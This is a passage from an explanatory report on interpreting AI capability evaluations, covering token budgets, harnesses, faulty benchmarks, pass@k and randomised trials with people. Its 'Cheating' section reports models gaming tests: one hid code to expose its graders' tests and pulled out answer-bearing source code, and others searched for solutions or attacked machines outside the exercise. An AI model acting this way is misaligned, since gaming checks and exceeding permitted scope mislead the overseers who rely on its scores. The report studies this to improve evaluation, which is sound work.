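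The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. Newer models make better use of a large budget, and over the past year the trend in AISI's cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Attackers can afford large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who wants to know what criminals could do with a model therefore has little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, and a developer that relies on an inability argument would have to justify any cap it chose.

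In that study, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Later evidence suggests that this gain shrinks at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the one before. Assuming a constant gain per doubling would therefore overestimate performance at very large budgets.

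The benefit of a larger budget also differs between models. In *Proof of Time* (2026), agents judged scientific ideas with a limit of 15, 30 or 50 messages. Anthropic's Claude models gained most from the higher limits, while OpenAI's GPT models levelled off earlier. A budget correction measured on one company's model may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves they need compared with humans. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

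The lower score comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The two headline scores differ in a further condition, the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the full comparison, of which these are four of the six rows:

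| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at "high" effort. At maximum effort, the whole test also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 in the standard harness.

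OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's test of Astra later showed a larger gap in points.

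The adapter is closer to the conditions of someone using Astra in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, because both retain reasoning and condense long conversations. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead on that harness was still large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

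A harness designed for a particular model doesn't always help. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. It found no sign that the specialised tools gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 longer time horizons. This may be because METR's harnesses already gave the models what they needed, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness left out something important.

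Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup of the computers running a test can also move coding scores by several percentage points. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on six configurations, and the gap between the least and most generous was 6 points, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). The extra capacity mostly prevented spurious crashes up to about three times the specified resources. Beyond that, it let agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so that they no longer distort the scores.

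### Cheating

A score can also change after the test is over, because someone has to decide what counts as a success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the model often cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) therefore calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

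| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure.

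For a buyer who wants software written, 11.3 hours is the most sensible starting point, because a stolen answer to a test is no use in a real project. For someone estimating dangerous capability, the figure may be too low, because it counts those attempts as failures when Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. But counting them as successes would credit Sol with a skill it didn't show. Rescoring can't show what Sol would have done without the shortcut, so testers would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

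METR instead used other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores from Sol's developer, OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Other models besides Sol also try to cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI reported that every model it had checked attempted to cheat in some of its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and achieves the goal by an unintended shortcut. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. AISI used another AI model to look for such actions in the records, and that model may have missed some, so the counts are minimums.

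The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that one of them, GPT-5.4, tried to cheat at a rate of 14.1%. If every attempt had succeeded and gone unnoticed, cheating could have inflated GPT-5.4's score by up to 14 points. AISI's staff read the records by hand before they publish a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the published results. Testers who rely on automatic scoring alone don't have this protection. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

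### Faulty tests

Even when the model follows the rules, the test may mark its answer incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from the history of open-source software projects. The model must fix a problem given a written description, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Companies cited the benchmark for well over a year before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended dropping it.

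OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 tries and asked at least six software engineers to review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the flawed tests required something the task description didn't mention. One test accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name a programmer could not have known to use. Tests like this reject correct work and make a model look worse than it is.

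OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores rather than lowering them. Every model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

It is hard to tell which flaw has the larger effect. OpenAI audited only tasks that models tended to fail, where reviewers are likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly turn up in tasks that models appeared to solve, which OpenAI didn't audit. The evidence that the benchmark rejects correct solutions is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that the overall score is too low.

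OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automatic screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software engineers judged 249 of these broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Many of the tests are again too strict, but some check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged such weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69.

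The best published score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. A model that failed every broken task could not score much above 70%. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can't explain all of these passes. The model may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or remembered them from training. It would therefore be wrong to add 30 points to a SWE-bench Pro score or to subtract them. The better correction is to remove the broken tasks and rescore the rest.

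Repairing faulty tasks is better still. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 tasks and compared the same agents' pass rates before and after. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable, and every task in the repaired version has now been solved. Faulty tasks could also explain part of the plateau that McFadyen and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro, since a larger budget doesn't help a model if the test rejects its correct fix. Even a sound test doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, so expert reviewers have to judge that.

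### One success or eight

A programmer who lets a model try a task eight times, and can test each result, needs only one good attempt. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund eight times a day needs all eight to go right. Researchers use different measures for these two cases. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

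pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model solves a task 70% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is 1 − 0.3⁸, or 99.99%, and its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. A programmer who needs only one success will almost certainly get it, but a company that needs every attempt to succeed will very likely see at least one failure.

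Readers can't usually apply these formulas to a published score, because a benchmark average of 70% hides how the successes are spread over the tasks. Three imaginary benchmarks with the same average show the difference:

| What is behind the 70% average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves every task 70% of the time | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| It solves half the tasks 95% of the time and half 45% of the time | 99.6% | 33% |
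| It always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 70% | 70% |

Putting the average into the formulas gives the first row, which is the extreme case. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, this method overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k. Testers can avoid the error only by running each task several times.

Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. An ambiguous instruction can mislead the model on every attempt, and an outage can stop eight attempts made in the same hour. Attempts within one conversation are linked even more closely, because the model can see its previous answers. On four of the five benchmarks in the AISI experiment, at least 92% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

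Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. An attacker trying to get into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, but a student who asks a chatbot a hard chemistry question usually doesn't, so the score for a single answer is a better guide for the student.

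Extra attempts also use up budget. The researchers calculated the effect of dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts instead of using them all on one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse there with ten short attempts than with one long one, apparently because hard maths problems need long, uninterrupted work.

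The choice of success rate makes a similar difference to time horizons. The 2025 measurements that Bengio and colleagues cite match METR's for GPT-5, which tdko, a forum user, gives as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve (a logistic function of the logarithm of task length) to a model's results. The curve that passes through GPT-5's two points is

odds of success = (137 / t)^0.815

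where t is the task length in minutes. At 25 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, which is 80%. Following the curve further down gives a 95% horizon of just under 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. Nobody should plan around those last two numbers, because they extend the curve well past the points that define it, and a few faulty tasks could change them completely. They do show how little a 50% horizon of two hours promises to someone who needs a system to work almost every time.

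As with the 70% benchmarks, a model with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes may solve most 25-minute tasks every time and a few of them never. Its success rate on any particular 25-minute task is therefore not necessarily 80%.

### Failing tools and reworded requests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly and deliberately changed the test conditions. The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They kept only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

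One study ran each task five times under identical conditions. It scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over the tasks. A task that the model always solves or always fails scores 1, while one that it solves 70% of the time scores only 0.16. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The study's overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures. Over two years of releases, that score improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose much more.

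Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The formula may also contribute, since a weak model that reliably fails the hard tasks gets full marks for consistency on them.

The researchers then made three kinds of change:

- They injected faults, such as failed calls to a tool, with a probability of 20%.
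- They altered the format of the tools and data, for instance by renaming fields.
- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction.

Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. The researchers find it odd that models can handle real technical failures yet do worse when the wording changes. The kind of fault may partly explain this. If each call to a tool fails independently one time in five, an agent that tries three times succeeds 99.2% of the time. An outage can last for an hour and block every retry, so good results in this test are weak evidence of how models would handle one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

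The study also used only one harness per benchmark. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for models where it was adjustable. This keeps variation between runs low, so users who choose a higher temperature for better results may see less consistent behaviour than the study found.

### Combining corrections

The effects in these experiments differ greatly in size and are specific to the models and tasks tested. METR's time horizon for Sol varied by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was treated. GPT-5's horizon is more than five times longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%. A larger budget lengthened AISI's cyber horizon sevenfold, but on HealthBench a budget more than 600 times larger raised the score by a third of a point.

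The effect of one condition can depend on the others, so effects measured separately can't always be added to predict a new result. In ARC Prize's table, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard harness. It added less than one point in the Provider Adapter, because Astra already scored 98% there at low effort. Adding the 45 points from the standard harness to that 98% would predict a score of 143%.

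Testers can avoid this by changing the conditions together, but they still have to choose which combinations to run. A controlled test can show what happens at 50 million tokens or with a 20% fault rate, but not whether a hospital will pay for that many tokens per case or how often its booking system goes down. The hospital has to supply that information, and can then ask for a test at its own budget, in the harness it plans to use and with requests worded by its own staff.

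## Tests with people: expert review and randomised trials

Most of the tests described so far scored a model's output automatically, with no user involved. In an expert review, specialists judge a model's finished work by the standard they would apply to a colleague's, which corrects for scoring rules that are easier to satisfy than a professional. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use the AI and then compare how the two groups do. The result therefore also depends on whether users ask the right question and recognise a good answer.

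### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Open-source software projects have maintainers, programmers who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR compared their decisions with the automatic scores from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended dropping because of its faulty tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written. METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

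The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written and that the projects had accepted at the time. They accepted only about 68% of these. Reviewers differ in taste, and here they had to judge old problems without their usual automatic checks. A rejected AI change is therefore not always a bad one, since almost a third of the changes known to be good met the same fate. METR corrects for this by division:

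corrected rate = share of AI changes accepted ÷ share of known good changes accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the corrected rate is 34% ÷ 68%, or 50%. Changes that failed the automatic tests count as rejected. The automatic score needs no such correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

The maintainers' figure was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Someone who had read the benchmark score as the share of tasks a project would consider done should have cut it by about two fifths.

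The division assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, a raw 34% would correspond to about 41% rather than 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw 34% could correspond to anything from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

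METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change the automatic tests rejected. It checked this on 27 tasks, not chosen at random, and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's audit found that overly strict tests were considerably more common, so the true share of changes maintainers would accept may be somewhat higher than METR's figure.

A single correction wouldn't have suited even these three projects, because the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The right correction also depends on which faults matter to the user. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Verbosity and conventions hardly matter in a script that someone will run once and delete, so taking off 24 points would be too much in that case.

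The maintainers' standard makes a larger difference to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the direction of this result more than the exact numbers, because the benchmark has few long tasks. It is unclear whether the gap is widening. The maintainers' figure rose almost 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

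The 24-point gap is a reasonable first correction for an agent that works unattended, but it is probably too large for a team that gives the agent comments and lets it revise. Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. Better prompts might also have removed many of the complaints about style, and METR doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on what the models can do. An assessor who wants to know whether a model could write malware has no reason to apply the part of the gap that comes from style, because malware doesn't have to follow a project's conventions.

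### Research graded by the people who had done it

In most benchmarks for AI research, an agent tries to improve a number that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used experts to test research that is harder to check automatically. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good but still unpublished research paper. That paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the findings and can't look them up, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

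The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. The original authors scored the results 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents handled all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, gave up on them within hours, and wrote up the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger token budget, which helped on some benchmarks, would probably have done little here.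 When the researchers reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, it spent its whole budget in about two days and failed in much the same way.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The zero-failure formula also applies to zero successes, and two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 78%. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

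The study also has no equivalent of METR's 68% baseline, because nobody mixed a human paper in with the AI ones. That could matter a lot at NeurIPS, where an experiment with two committees reviewing the same submissions suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second try. In this case, the faults were probably too basic for random variation between reviewers to explain the result. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

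The result qualifies claims that agents can do AI research by separating two skills that a single benchmark score tends to combine. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did not. A forecast that discounted every part of the claim equally would have underestimated the agents' engineering.

### Novices in a laboratory

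Experts can grade a model's output, but assessing the risk of biological weapons requires knowing what a person can do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial to measure this. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

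Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 77 in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The 76 in the internet group had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

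Written tests had suggested something very different. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on parts of it, and the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Those models are newer than the ones in the trial, but Hong and colleagues note that the leading models of 2025 already beat experts on tests of this kind. Biology novices who took the virology test with AI help scored 28%. Much of the models' advantage therefore disappeared when novices had to use them, even on a written test.

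AI can still help novices a great deal with work at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Both this study and the laboratory trial assigned people at random, so the groups differed only by chance and in their access to AI. Such trials therefore measure what AI adds to the tools people already have. A model can score 60% on a test and add nothing for someone who would have found the same information elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

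The usual explanation for the laboratory result is that bench work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenged this by re-examining one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and only 12 had made the right product, a success rate of 21% at the bench. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong pieces and used those. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could work, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

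Choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If so, the gap between written scores and laboratory results should be smaller with current models. The 41% doesn't show how the other participants would have done with a correct plan, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench.

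### What four successes against five can rule out

Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. "No significant difference" means that the interval includes 1, as an interval this wide would for almost any modest effect.

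The trial turned out to be too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people in either group completed the tasks that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, here a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting that rise would require roughly 320 people per group, about four times the actual group size.

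As with a clean result on a small safety test, finding no significant difference in a trial this small is only weak evidence that there is no effect.

Outcomes that more people reach carry more information. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the main result, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) This analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but it makes a small benefit more likely than none.

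How to use the interval depends on the claim. A company that sells an AI laboratory assistant can't cite this trial as evidence that its product works. An assessor of biological risk shouldn't conclude from it that the models are harmless, and would do better to start from the upper end, 2.6, than from 1.4. Even 2.6 is not a worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn, because the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and newer models and specialised tools exist. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would first have to obtain.

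### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the same task at several stages, so it could show more precisely than the laboratory trial where the models' knowledge was lost. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to name medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

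| | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model talking to a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Model's suggestions during real conversations | about 69% | not measured |
| Final answers of people using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people with a chatbot, and had 1.76 times their odds of correctly naming a condition. Comparing the model's exam-like score with its users' performance would have shown a large drop, but it took a control group to show that the chatbot gave no measurable benefit.

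The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% happened in two stages, with different causes. First, people didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out relevant information, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. That helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. Second, people often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

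The models contributed to the confusion. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues had a second model play the patient, which developers might prefer because trials with people are slow and expensive. The simulated patients were more successful and more uniform than real ones. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. How often they named the right conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did. Exam questions were no better at predicting real participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario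 right.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. The task was also easier than real life in one respect, because each scenario came as a complete written description that people could copy from. These differences make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't suggest that real users would come close to the chatbot's 94.9%.

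### Programmers who won't work without AI

Professional programmers have more practice with AI tools than patients do. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with sixteen experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers described real tasks from their own software projects in advance, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models of the time could solve around half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later work with maintainers makes the contrast between that score and the slowdown slightly less surprising.

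Earlier trials had found the opposite, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) lists two such results. Developers writing a small web server were 55.8% more productive with AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. These results can all be right, because someone who knows a large project thoroughly has less to gain from an assistant than someone who starts from an empty file. The 19% figure therefore applies to expert maintainers with early-2025 tools and to few others.

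Researchers also measure productivity in different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures across the research on coding assistants, of which a typical study uses five. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied 59 computer science students. Those who used coding agents produced more but understood their code less well and then found it harder to extend, so a trial that ended after the first task would have recorded only the increase in output.

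METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern is that the estimates probably understate the speedup.

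The cause is selection of both developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer keeps the first three out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the measured saving is 5%. Random assignment can't correct this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

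METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse. Some participants didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR therefore calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up, though it believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

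*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of 6% in METR's data, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer. Weighting the results to correct for the missing tasks and people gives about 20%, but the author chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to work without AI, but would cost more. Giving developers set tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but would make the work less like their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but would drive away even more of the people who rely on AI. Comparison groups will be harder to find as the tools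 become more useful.

### Old models in new papers

A trial nearly always describes a system that its readers have stopped using, because recruiting people, getting ethical approval, running the sessions and analysing the results takes longer than developers take to replace a model. Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, sixteen months after they finished collecting data. Hong and colleagues took six months, but two new models came out during their eight-week trial. Newer models have since overtaken both.

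Some parts of a result go out of date faster than others. A newer model may no longer recommend the wrong pieces of DNA, but a worried patient may still forget to mention a symptom. In the medical trial, the models suggested a relevant condition about 72% as often in conversations with users as they did alone, and users then chose a relevant condition about half as often as the models suggested one. If both ratios stayed the same, even a model that was perfect on its own would lead only about 36% of users to a relevant condition. The ratios could well improve, because a better model might ask about missing symptoms or suggest one condition instead of two. Researchers can check by repeating the conversations with a new model, without rebuilding the whole trial.

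Three trials that appeared in October and November 2026 show how much the results still depend on the set-up. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes one in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave an AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen group of the 133 patent lawyers taking part. Independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used the tool. After 90 days the tool raised quality by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to lift an average draft to about the 65th percentile. When the lawyers later reviewed an application without AI, only those with at least seven years' experience had improved. Google paid for the study, and 42 of the 133 lawyers didn't complete it.

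Researchers at the University of Maryland randomly gave some classes access to an AI assistant. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that Bean and colleagues had tested two years earlier. Final grades were 2.9 points out of 100 lower in the classes with access, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among students taking the same courses, grades were 4.1 points lower with access, a statistically significant difference.

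Only 14.6% of the students with access ever opened the assistant. If they alone had caused the 2.9-point drop, their scores would have had to fall by about 20 points on average. Chance differences between classes more likely explain much of the drop, since 30 instructors provide far fewer independent comparisons than 2,379 students. The trial measures the effect of offering the tool, which a university needs to know before buying it, but it can't show how the tool affects students who use it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from AI that instructors had designed for their own courses.

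Nearly all of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes the same about randomised field experiments with programmers, and adds that studies comparing models of different sizes have used artificial tasks. This research therefore offers little help to a company that already uses AI and wants to know whether a model that scores ten points higher is worth the price.

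## Records of systems in use

Hospitals, software companies and road-safety agencies routinely collect records of deployed systems. These records cover real conditions on a scale that trials can't match, such as 50 million miles of driving. But use of the AI wasn't randomly assigned, and most of the records were collected for other purposes, so a figure drawn from them may also need correcting.

### The Epic sepsis model

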